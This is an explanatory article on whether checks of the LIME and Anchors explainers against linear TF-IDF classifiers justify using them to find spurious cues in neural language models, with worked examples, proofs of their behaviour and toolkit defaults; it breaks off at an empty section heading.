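# Do faithfulness checks of LIME and Anchors on linear text classifiers justify using them to find spurious cues in neural language models?

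## The question and the terms it needs

A text classifier sorts documents into a few classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and acceptable comments. Developers train it on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy on a test set, which is a part of the same data that they held back from training. The strongest classifiers today are neural language models, large networks trained on text, and nobody can tell just from their parameters why they put a document in a given class. LIME and Anchors are two methods that explain individual decisions by pointing to words in the document. Researchers have checked both on linear classifiers, much simpler models in which the weight of every word is visible, so they can compare an explanation with the weights the model used. It is an open question how far a good result on that check justifies using either method to audit a neural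 language model for reliance on something it should not use.

### High scores for the wrong reason

The auditor worries because a test set usually shares the quirks of the training data. A *spurious cue*, or shortcut, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. A classifier that has learned one does well on the test set but may do badly on text from elsewhere. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) instead defines a shortcut as a decision rule that the model has learned and that one would not expect to hold after a slight shift in the data.

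Spurious cues are well studied in natural language inference, where a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For the standard datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, paid crowd workers saw a premise and wrote the hypotheses, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. The researchers then split the test set by whether this classifier had succeeded. The best of three neural models given both sentences scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the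 examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The overall score hid this difference, but the gap doesn't show that the model relied on negation words in particular, and some of the examples the classifier got wrong may be inherently harder.

Few training examples counter a model's reliance on negation words. In the MultiNLI training split that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses, only 1,521 of 206,175 examples combine a negation word with the label "entailed". In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the top contradiction features in a hypothesis-only model.

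Toxicity detection has a similar problem with identity words. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural classifier, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. The researchers measured the bias with 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates, and reduced it by adding 4,620 harmless passages to the training data. On the ordinary test set, the original model had an AUC of 0.960 and the repaired one 0.959, so this measure did not reveal the difference in bias (AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one). Such repairs also tend to be partial. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with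 Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that the sixth version of a toxicity model had less of this bias than the first, but still some.

### Linear classifiers, where the truth is visible

A *linear text classifier* gives each word a fixed weight, adds up the weighted word values and compares the sum with a threshold. In the notation of Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, it assigns document $z$ to the positive class when

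$$\sum_j \lambda_j\,\varphi(z)_j + \lambda_0 > 0,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the weight of word $j$, $\varphi(z)_j$ its value in the document and $\lambda_0$ a constant that sets the threshold. Logistic regression, which also turns the sum into a probability, belongs to this family.

The word values usually come from *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A word's value is high if it occurs often in the document and few documents in the corpus contain it:

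$$\varphi(z)_j = m_j(z)\,v_j, \qquad v_j = \ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1.$$

Here $m_j(z)$ counts the occurrences of the word in the document, $N$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $N_j$ the number that contain the word. Take an invented corpus of 999 documents and a review in which only three words matter, with $\lambda_0 = 0$:

| Word | Documents containing it | $v_j$ | Times in review | TF-IDF value | Weight | Contribution |
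|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 999 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 | +0.1 | +0.30 |
| good | 99 | 3.30 | 2 | 6.61 | +0.8 | +5.28 |
| refund | 9 | 5.61 | 1 | 5.61 | −0.9 | −5.04 |

The contributions add up to 0.54, so the review is narrowly classified as positive. "Refund" has the largest weight, but "good" makes the largest contribution because it occurs twice. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) point out in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* that this product of weight and TF-IDF value gives an unambiguous ranking of the words in a document. A *known-weight check* compares an explainer's output with that ranking or with the weights themselves.

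Two details complicate the comparison. First, common software also divides all the values by the length of the whole vector, so deleting one word changes the value of every word that remains. In the example, this division turns 3.00, 6.61 and 5.61 into 0.33, 0.72 and 0.61. Second, the contributions add up to the classifier's raw score, not to its probability. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) therefore compare explanations of the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities), which for logistic regression split into one term per word.

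### Weights, rules and faithfulness

LIME and Anchors are *local explainers*, which means they explain one prediction at a time. They do this by querying the model on altered copies of the input, without access to its internals, so an auditor can run the same code on a three-word toy model and on a large language model.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model to the predictions on those copies and returns one coefficient per word. Anchors returns a rule, which is a short set of words whose presence keeps the prediction the same with high probability. For a favourable restaurant review, one anchor consists of "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its precision is 0.97, which means that the model still classifies 97% of altered copies containing those four words as positive.

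The main reason for treating LIME and Anchors together is that both present their output as highlighted words. Lopardo and Garreau warn against assuming that the two methods will highlight the same words. They built a logistic classifier with a weight of +5 for "good", −1 for "love" and zero for everything else, and explained a positive prediction on a text containing both words. LIME gave both words nonzero coefficients, while Anchors returned only "good". Neither output is wrong, because a LIME coefficient estimates how strongly and in which direction a word affects the prediction, while an anchor lists words that are enough to produce it.

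*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, but the highlights would not reflect how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise keeping human judgement of explanations out of any measurement of faithfulness.

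The distinction matters when looking for spurious cues. If a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue, a faithful explanation should reveal it, whereas an explainer that tends to produce sensible-looking highlights would hide it. But faithfulness to a neural model is hard to measure because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers use proxy measures instead, and the results differ from task to task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open validation problem. Linear classifiers avoid the difficulty because the correct explanation can be determined without human judgment.

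### Two readings of a passed check

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) give the most direct argument for checking explainers on linear models in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*. They write that guaranteeing an explainer's behaviour on a cutting-edge model is difficult, perhaps impossible, but that one can "at least ensure that everything works on simple, already interpretable models". Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) had already argued in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that without guarantees on simple models, using an explainer on vastly more complex ones looks like "a risky bet". The check has since become fairly routine. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) applies it to a newer explainer, FRED, and acknowledges that TF-IDF is not the most recent technique but permits exact formulas. Researchers chose linear models because they are tractable,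 so any resemblance to a language model needs a separate argument.

The phrase "at least" allows two different conclusions. The more modest one is that passing is a necessary condition, so a method that cannot recover weights we can read directly from the model is ruled out. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) draw this conclusion in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, where they test LIME and other explainers on models that are sums of separate terms. They argue that an explainer that underperforms on these models should not be expected to do well on black boxes. Other papers make similarly modest claims. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) presents its test as a necessary condition that leaves other aspects of faithfulness to examine, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues present theirs as an "initial verification".

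The ambitious reading treats passing the check as positive evidence that the method works on a language model. Few authors say this explicitly, but an auditor needs it to be true if the check is to justify using the tool. It requires a further premise, that whatever made the explainer accurate on the linear model is still present in the neural one. Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a method may be faithful enough for some models and tasks but not for others is a reason for caution about this premise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the related argument that the axioms theorists ask explainers to satisfy work as sanity checks but do not define what makes an explanation correct or fit for its purpose.

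Some invented numbers show how much the two readings can differ. Suppose that 95% of the explainers that work on language models would pass a linear check, and that 80% of those that don't work there would also pass. An auditor who starts by giving an explainer a 50% chance of working on language models would raise that to 54% after a pass and lower it to 20% after a failure. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure here because so many of the explainers that don't work would pass too. For LIME, there is reason to fear that the real figure is also high, because its explanation is itself a linear model, which makes a linear classifier close to the easiest test anyone could choose for it.

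Even the modest reading is a rule of thumb. Carmichael and Scheirer measured LIME's error on credit data as a cosine distance, where zero means agreement with the truth. The error was 0.949 for a generalized additive model, which is a sum of smooth curves, and 0.193 for a neural network with the same kind of additive structure. The data were tables of numbers and the networks were unusually tidy, so the result is weak evidence about text, but it shows that poor performance on the model that looks simpler need not carry over to the neural one.

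### Three jobs for an explainer

"Finding spurious cues" covers three tasks, and the same evidence about an explainer may be enough to justify using it for one task but far too little for another.

The least demanding task is to confirm a suspected cue. The auditor already has a word in mind and wants to know whether the model relies on it. Explainers can disagree badly even here. Bastings and colleagues apply four methods to the same prediction by BERT, a widely used language model, on a film review. The token "eastwood" gets the highest score from one method, the lowest from LIME and another, and a middling score from the fourth. A developer who suspected the model of reacting to names could not tell from these scores whether it did. A highlight on "nobody" also doesn't settle whether the model used the word improperly, since real contradictions contain negations too. The auditor can test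 a suspected word without any explainer by changing it and watching the prediction, which is in effect what Dixon and colleagues did with their templates.

Explainers seem most attractive for discovering unknown cues, and Ribeiro and colleagues give a good example. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages split equally between the same two subjects. An auditor could easily encounter this cue, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and ten posts drawn at random would include it about 92% of the time. "Gay" appears in only 0.5% of comments, so an auditor who reads the explanations of 100 random comments has a 61% chance of never meeting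 the word, however faithful the explainer is. Discovery therefore depends on the explainer, on which documents the auditor looks at, and on whether a person recognises the cue once it appears.

Clearing a model, that is, concluding that it relies on no spurious cue, is the most demanding use of these methods, because any kind of missed cue can make the conclusion wrong. Anchors looks for the shortest sufficient set of words, so it can omit a cue that only adds support to a prediction other words already secure. Some cues are not words. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral, and that a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments. A model could exploit sentence length on every example, and no highlighted word would reveal it.

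## How LIME and Anchors explain one classified text

LIME and Anchors alter the text in different ways and compute different things from the classifier's outputs, and both differences affect whether a spurious cue shows up in an explanation. The invented film review "Reelpost: excellent acting, and the plot held me until midnight" has ten distinct words. "Reelpost" is a tag that a website attaches to every review it publishes. If most of the website's reviews in the training data were favourable, a classifier may have learned to use the tag as evidence of a favourable review.

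### LIME fits a weighted linear model

By default, LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of the review. For each copy, it draws a number from one to ten, all equally likely, and randomly picks that many of the review's ten distinct words to delete. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word. One copy might read "excellent and plot held midnight". LIME records which words remain in each copy as a row of ten ones and zeros.

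LIME then runs the classifier on every copy and normally records the probability of the class it is explaining, although Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 definition also allows a yes-or-no label. If there are more than two classes, LIME explains each one separately.

Copies that keep more of the review count for more. LIME measures the cosine distance between a copy's row and a row of ten ones, and Mardaoui and Garreau show that this distance depends only on the share of words deleted. A copy that has lost $s$ of $d$ distinct words gets the weight

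$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the bandwidth. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the software because the code multiplies distances by 100. For the ten-word review, a copy weighs 0.98 if it has lost one word, 0.50 if it has lost five and 0.02 if it has lost nine. Even after this weighting, the average copy lacks a third of its words, so the "local" in LIME's full name (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers texts quite far from the original.

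Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can change the sign of a word's coefficient. In one of their examples, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

The last computation is a ridge regression. LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i - \beta^\top z_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2,$$

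where $y_i$ is the classifier's output on copy $i$ and $z_i$ is the copy's row of ones and zeros, plus a constant entry for the intercept. The second term pulls the coefficients towards zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the default, and thousands of copies of a text with a few dozen distinct words, it makes almost no difference.

By default, the user then sees the coefficients of at most ten words, so a cue that ranks eleventh does not appear. According to LIME's documentation, the software fits a model with all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients, or adds words one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. The software also returns an $R^2$ value, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. A low value means that no set of word weights describes the classifier well on these copies.

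Two more defaults affect an audit. LIME splits the text at every character other than a letter, digit or underscore, so a punctuation cue cannot get a coefficient and a web address is split into several words. LIME also gives each distinct word a single coefficient, regardless of how often or where it occurs. For classifiers that use word order, the documentation describes an alternative that replaces words position by position with the string "UNKWORDZ". Neural language models use word order, so the default may average the effects of a word that raises a class's score in one sentence and lowers it in another.

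### Anchors searches for a sufficient rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced their second method, Anchors, because a LIME coefficient does not show which other texts it applies to. They trained a neural sentiment classifier, and LIME's explanation of one of its predictions gave "not" a positive influence. That fits "not bad", but a reader who applied it to "not good" would be wrong, because "not" has a negative influence there. An anchor for the first case contains both "not" and "bad", and it applies only to texts that contain both words.

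Anchors requires less information from the classifier than LIME does. According to the project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, it requires only a function that takes raw text and returns a class number. Anchors therefore cannot detect changes in the classifier's probabilities that leave the predicted class the same.

To test a candidate set of words, Anchors makes copies of the text that keep those words and replace each of the remaining words with the token "UNK" with probability 1/2. For the candidate "excellent", one copy of the review might read "UNK excellent acting UNK the UNK held UNK UNK midnight". LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, but Anchors replaces each occurrence independently, so a frequently repeated word is unlikely to disappear completely. Anchors looks for the shortest set of words for which at least 95% of the copies keep the original prediction (a precision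 of at least 0.95).

Ribeiro and colleagues originally stated the aim differently. They wanted the rule with the largest *coverage* among those that are precise enough. A rule's coverage is the probability that a random copy satisfies it. When a coin flip decides whether each word is kept, the two aims nearly coincide. A copy then keeps one given word half the time and two given words a quarter of the time, so a shorter rule has more coverage.

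A text of 20 words has more than a million possible subsets, so Anchors builds its rule one word at a time. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each word in turn and keeps the most precise candidate. If that candidate's precision is below 0.95, Anchors tries adding a second word, and so on.

Anchors has to query the model to estimate each candidate rule's precision, the share of altered copies that keep the original prediction. To spend few queries on clearly bad rules, it uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for "bandit" problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machine in as few plays as possible. KL-LUCB keeps a range of plausible precisions for each rule. In every round, it tests more altered copies for the rule with the highest estimated precision and for the rival whose range reaches highest, which narrows both ranges. It stops once the rival could be better by at most a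 small tolerance. Anchors then keeps sampling the winner until it is confident that the true precision is above or below 0.95.

The answer is still approximate, to a degree that depends on the software. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten candidates in each round and set the tolerance to 0.1. By default, the text module in Seldon's widely used Alibi toolkit (`alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text`) keeps one candidate, sets the tolerance to 0.15, and stops at the first rule that passes. A search that keeps only one candidate cannot undo a poor first choice, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues switched to keeping several.

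### What stands in for a missing word

In the 2018 paper, Anchors replaces a word with a random word of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official release does not include this method. It uses the token "UNK" by default and offers BERT as an alternative, which the README recommends. For a TF-IDF classifier that has never seen "UNK", the default amounts to deleting the word, while a language model has to process a strange sentence.

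The method of replacing words can change the anchor even when the classifier is linear. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* trains a logistic regression on word counts and explains why it classifies this line as negative: "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". Five ways of replacing words led to five different anchors.

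| Replacement for missing words | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "UNK" | flashy | 0.99 |
| One of the 100 most similar words | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| One of the 20 most similar words, favouring the closest | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| Language model, all gaps filled at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| Language model, gaps filled one by one | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

The classifier is the same in every row. With "UNK", a missing word contributes nothing, and "flashy" is nearly always enough to keep the prediction negative. A language model may fill the gap with praise, such as "deeply enjoyable", which takes more negative words to outweigh. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since Seldon shows one run per setting and several rules may have qualified.

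The classifier counts "exercise" as a sign of a bad review. An auditor would want to know this because the word is neutral in itself, although critics do write dismissively of "an exercise in style". Four of the five anchors include the word, but the one from the default setting omits it.

### One linear classifier, two correct answers

Suppose that the classifier of the "Reelpost" review computes

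$$\text{score} = 3.5\,[\text{excellent}] + 3\,[\text{Reelpost}] - 1,$$

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, and that it predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. It ignores the other eight words. The review scores 5.5. With only "excellent" it would score 2.5, with only the tag 2, and with neither −1. The prediction is therefore positive unless both words are missing.

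Anchors starts with the empty rule. A random copy lacks both words a quarter of the time, so the empty rule has a precision of 0.75. Adding a word that the classifier ignores doesn't raise the precision, but adding either "excellent" or "Reelpost" raises it to 1. Each word alone is a valid anchor of the shortest possible length, and the definition doesn't favour either one. Lopardo and colleagues observed that the official code picks at random when several rules qualify. An auditor may therefore see only "excellent", which looks like a good reason for a positive prediction, and miss the tag.

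Running Anchors again could reveal the omitted tag. If the two words are equally likely to come up, the chance that five independent runs all omit the tag is about 3%. But the runs must be independent. Alibi's text explainer has a default random seed of 0, so an auditor who recreates it for each run without changing the seed will repeat the same draws.

LIME's coefficients depend on which output of the classifier it approximates. The next table gives them for this review at the default bandwidth, using the logistic function to convert the score into a probability. LIME approaches these values as the number of copies grows. They omit the ridge penalty, which would lower them by about 0.2% at 5,000 copies.

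| Output that LIME approximates | "excellent" | "Reelpost" | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Label (1 or 0) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

When LIME explains the raw score, it recovers the classifier's weights, because the score is a sum of one term per word. When it explains the label, "excellent" and the tag get equal coefficients, because either one is enough to produce the label. These coefficients are well below 1 because deleting "excellent" changes the label only in copies that have also lost the tag, which make up about a third of the copies by weight. When LIME explains the probability, it keeps the two words in the same order as their weights, but the fit is imperfect. In all three cases the tag gets a large coefficient, so an auditor who reads the list would see it.

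The threshold also affects what Anchors returns. If the constant changes from −1 to −4 and both weights stay the same, the review still counts as positive, with a score of 2.5, but neither word is enough without the other, so Anchors has to return both. LIME's coefficients for the raw score stay at 3.5 and 3. The tag has the same weight in both classifiers, but whether Anchors has to report it depends on how far the review's score is above zero.

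When a text contains even more redundant evidence for the prediction, Anchors may return an empty rule. If five words in a text were each sufficient, a random copy would contain at least one of them 97% of the time, so the empty rule would pass. Seldon's *Anchors* explains an empty anchor as a sign that the prediction hardly ever changes, whatever the explainer replaces, and adds that this is typical of very imbalanced datasets. Toxicity data, in which most comments are harmless, might well produce empty anchors.

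Anchors have the opposite problem close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a salary prediction that a model made with a probability of only 0.57. Its anchor lists nine conditions, including country, race, sex and occupation, from which a reader learns little except that almost any change would reverse the prediction. They suggest that LIME may be preferable in such cases.

LIME's coefficients are *average effects* over many damaged copies of the review, whereas the anchor "excellent" is a *sufficient set*, meaning words that are enough to keep this prediction. An auditor who suspects the tag wants to know whether "Reelpost" could make the classifier accept a bad review. It could, because the tag alone gives a score of 2. The anchor "excellent" doesn't show this. The other valid anchor, "Reelpost", would have shown it directly, and more plainly than any LIME coefficient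 on the probability or the label. Anchors is therefore not the worse tool for this job in principle, but on this review chance determines which valid anchor it returns.

Deleting the tag from the review also fails to show what the tag can do, because the prediction stays positive and its probability only falls from 0.996 to 0.924. To see that, the auditor would have to add the tag to a review that contains neither word, which would change the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

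Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that, like LIME, divide a prediction among its features. They argue that the results have meaning only relative to choices such as how the method alters the input, and that studies should report those choices. Their survey does not cover methods that produce rules, but Seldon's five anchors suggest that the advice also applies to Anchors.

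### Variants and toolkits

Researchers are still adapting both methods to language models. For Anchors, the main obstacle is the computation required. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds to explain one sentiment prediction by the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight language model. Their variant stores unfinished rules from earlier explanations and adapts them to similar texts, which cut the time to 59 seconds and the number of altered copies by 87%. The anchors grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average, because a reused rule can contain words that are unnecessary for the new text. A longer anchor can include more of the cues an auditor is looking for, but also more words that are irrelevant to the prediction.

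*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) avoids altered copies after an initial training phase. It trains a small network to predict importance scores from the language model's internal representation of each word, and reports more than 92% agreement with LIME and with SHAP, another method that assigns a weight to each word. This agreement shows that the network is a good substitute for LIME, but it is no evidence that either is faithful.

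Other variants change the copies. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent alternatives, so the classifier no longer receives fragments such as "movie bad". *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to generated text by removing whole sentences, so its explanations cannot single out a word.

Current toolkits may differ from the original software while keeping the method's name. *Interpreto* (2025) presents a library of ten attribution methods for language models that classify or generate text. By default, its version of LIME uses 100 altered copies instead of 5,000 and explains the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities, according to the documentation. The first and second rows of the table show this difference for the "Reelpost" example.

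## What has been proved for linear classifiers and simple word rules

Theorems for both methods relate their explanations to the weights of a linear classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to what each word contributes to the score. Lopardo and colleagues proved that Anchors picks words in order of their weights, scaled up for rare words. The same mathematics shows that if a classifier requires two words and the document contains one of them five times, Anchors wrongly leaves out the repeated word. The error bounds in both papers are far too loose to guarantee anything about a document of ordinary length, so both papers rely on experiments to show that the theorems describe what happens in practice.

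### LIME's coefficients approach a limit

LIME makes altered copies of a review by deleting words at random, so two runs on the same review give slightly different coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of copies grows, the coefficients approach a fixed vector that depends only on the classifier, the review and LIME's settings. The proof also applies to nonlinear classifiers, as long as their output is bounded, as a probability is.

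They also derived an exact formula for this vector. It becomes simple if the bandwidth is very large, so that every copy counts equally, and the review has many distinct words:

$$\beta_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ kept}]\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of distinct words, and $\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}]$ is the classifier's average output on copies that still contain word $j$. A word gets a large coefficient if the average output is higher on copies that contain it than on copies that contain a typical word.

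One example is a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "food" and 0 if it doesn't. Its average output is 1 on copies that contain "food". On copies that contain another given word, the average is 2/3, because those copies keep two-thirds of their other words on average. The coefficient of "food" is therefore 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and all other words get zero.

The coefficients are also additive, meaning that if a classifier's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this on two random forests, which average many decision trees. Additivity should help an auditor when a spurious cue adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever else the review contains, because the cue word's coefficient then rises by exactly that amount and no other coefficient changes. In a logistic regression, however, a cue adds a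 fixed amount only to the raw score, because the probability can rise only slightly once it is close to 1.

Additivity makes it possible to work out LIME's coefficients for simple word rules. At a large bandwidth and in a long review, a rule that requires $p$ words gives each of them a coefficient of about $6/((p+1)(p+2))$, which is 0.5 for two words and 0.3 for three. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the output equals

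$$[\text{food}] + [\text{about}][\text{everything}] - [\text{food}][\text{about}][\text{everything}].$$

The coefficient of "food" is then roughly 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the coefficients of "about" and "everything" are each roughly 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so all three words stand out from the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau also computed the exact values for the default bandwidth, and 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words gave values close to these.

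On text, LIME can give small nonzero coefficients to words that the classifier ignores. Garreau and von Luxburg had proved that the version of LIME for tables of numbers gives ignored inputs a coefficient of exactly zero, but Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text, and it is not true of every classifier. For a rule that requires two words, their formula gives every other word a coefficient of $-1/(d(d-1))$ at a large bandwidth, or about −0.001 in a review with 30 distinct words. This is harmless if the auditor looks at the sizes of the coefficients. But LIME lists up to ten words by default, so with such a rule most of the list would be words that the classifier ignores.

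### Where the factor of 1.36 comes from

For a linear classifier with normalised TF-IDF values, Mardaoui and Garreau obtained

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\varphi(z)_j,$$

or 1.36 times the word's contribution to the score. Since the factor is the same for every word, LIME ranks the words by their contributions, as a known-weight check requires.

The factor follows from the simplified formula. Normalisation divides by the vector's length, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. A copy that keeps the word "good" loses a third of the vector's squared length on average, which multiplies the value of "good" by about $1/\sqrt{2/3} \approx 1.225$. Two-thirds of the copies that keep some other given word also keep "good". Those copies lose a quarter of the squared length on average, so the value of "good" in them is about $1/\sqrt{3/4} \approx 1.155$ times the original.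 The copies without "good" count as zero, which brings the average over all copies that keep the other word to 0.770 times the original. The coefficient is therefore 3 × (1.225 − 0.770), or about 1.36, times the word's contribution. Without normalisation, 1.225 and 1.155 would both be 1, and the factor would be 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1.

Mardaoui and Garreau simplify this derivation by assuming an infinite bandwidth, although the default is 0.25, and by leaving out the step that selects ten words for display. They also assume that no single word accounts for much of the vector's length, but in the three-word review with "the", "good" and "refund", "good" makes up 52% of the squared length. A fuller version of their approximation lowers the factor to about 1.15 for a word that makes up half the squared length, so LIME somewhat understates what such a word contributes. A website's tag could be such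 a word if it appears many times in a short review.

The theorem also applies to a linear output, whereas LIME normally receives a probability. For logistic regression, the theorem covers only LIME's explanation of the raw score.

In experiments, the approximation was more accurate than these assumptions would suggest. Mardaoui and Garreau drew random weights for a linear model and ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words. The coefficients were close to 1.36 times the contributions, and a review with 52 distinct words gave similar results. At a bandwidth of 0.05, the formula overestimated the size of the coefficients.

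### Why a coefficient can change sign

As LIME is run on more perturbed copies of a text, its coefficients approach a limit that is different for each bandwidth. This is how the word "came" could have a negative coefficient at one bandwidth and a positive one at another, and using more copies would not settle which sign is right.

An invented classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose that "bad" lowers the output by 0.7, but that "not" and "bad" together raise it by 1:

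$$f = -0.7\,[\text{bad}] + [\text{not}][\text{bad}].$$

A review with both words gets 0.3. With a very small bandwidth, only nearly intact copies count. Deleting "bad" from such a copy usually lowers the output from 0.3 to 0, so the coefficient of "bad" is about +0.3. With a very large bandwidth, many of the copies that count have lost "not", and the coefficient is −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2. Both numbers describe the classifier correctly, but an auditor who sees only one could misjudge the effect of "bad" in this review.

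The simplest checks on models with known weights cannot reveal this problem, because when the output is a plain sum with one term per word, LIME's linear model fits perfectly and has the same coefficients at every bandwidth.

### Anchors can lose a repeated word

Lopardo and colleagues analysed an idealised version of Anchors, which they call exhaustive Anchors. It evaluates every non-empty set of words in the document using the set's exact precision. It keeps the sets with a precision of at least 0.95, then the shortest of those, and then the most precise. If several sets remain, it picks one at random.

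Exhaustive Anchors never returns a word that the classifier ignores, because leaving the word out would make the anchor shorter without changing its precision. The actual software can return such words. Lopardo and colleagues ran it 100 times on a logistic classifier that gave "indie" a weight of zero, and the word still appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They suspect the approximate search is the only cause.

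The repetition effect, by contrast, occurs even with an exhaustive search. Suppose that a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and that "good" occurs once. On the copies that Anchors makes to test the candidate "good", the prediction stays positive as long as at least one "very" survives. If "very" occurs $m$ times, the coin flips remove all of its occurrences with probability $2^{-m}$, so the precision of the anchor "good" is

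$$1 - 2^{-m}.$$

This is 0.9375 for four occurrences, below the threshold of 0.95, so the anchor must contain both words. For five occurrences it is 0.969, and "good" alone is enough. The official software behaved as predicted, with some random variation. When Lopardo and colleagues added a fifth occurrence to the review, "very" disappeared from most anchors.

Raising the threshold only increases the number of occurrences at which a required word drops out of the anchor, to seven for a threshold of 0.99. Several words can also drop out together. If a rule requires three words, and two of them occur five and six times, an anchor that omits both has a precision of 0.969 × 0.984 = 0.954.

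This effect could hide the kind of cue an auditor is looking for. For example, the "Reelpost" classifier with a constant of −4 calls a review positive only if it contains both "excellent" and the website's tag. If the website prints its tag five times in each review, exhaustive Anchors returns "excellent" alone, even though deleting all five copies of the tag would make the prediction negative. Running Anchors again would not reveal the tag, because "excellent" is the only single word that passes, so there is no tie to break at random.

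LIME does not have this problem, because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. Its coefficients for this classifier follow from additivity, since "both words are present" equals the sum of the two presence values minus "at least one is present". LIME's coefficients for the label were 0.35 each under the rule that needs only one of the two words, so they are 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 each under the rule that needs both, however often the tag appears.

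Anchors can also leave out a second set of words that would be enough to produce the same prediction. Lopardo and colleagues proved that if a classifier accepts documents containing either one particular word or a pair of other words, and a document contains all three, exhaustive Anchors returns only the single word. The following table compares this result with LIME's coefficients for a long review and a large bandwidth.

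| The classifier predicts "positive" if the review contains | LIME | Exhaustive Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| "food" | food 1 | food |
| "very" and "good", once each | very 0.5, good 0.5 | very, good |
| "very" and "good", with "very" five times | very 0.5, good 0.5 | good |
| "food", or both "about" and "everything" | food 0.7, about 0.2, everything 0.2 | food |

In the last row, "food" is a correct anchor. But if "about" and "everything" together were a spurious cue, the auditor could find it only in a document without "food".

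### The order in which Anchors picks words

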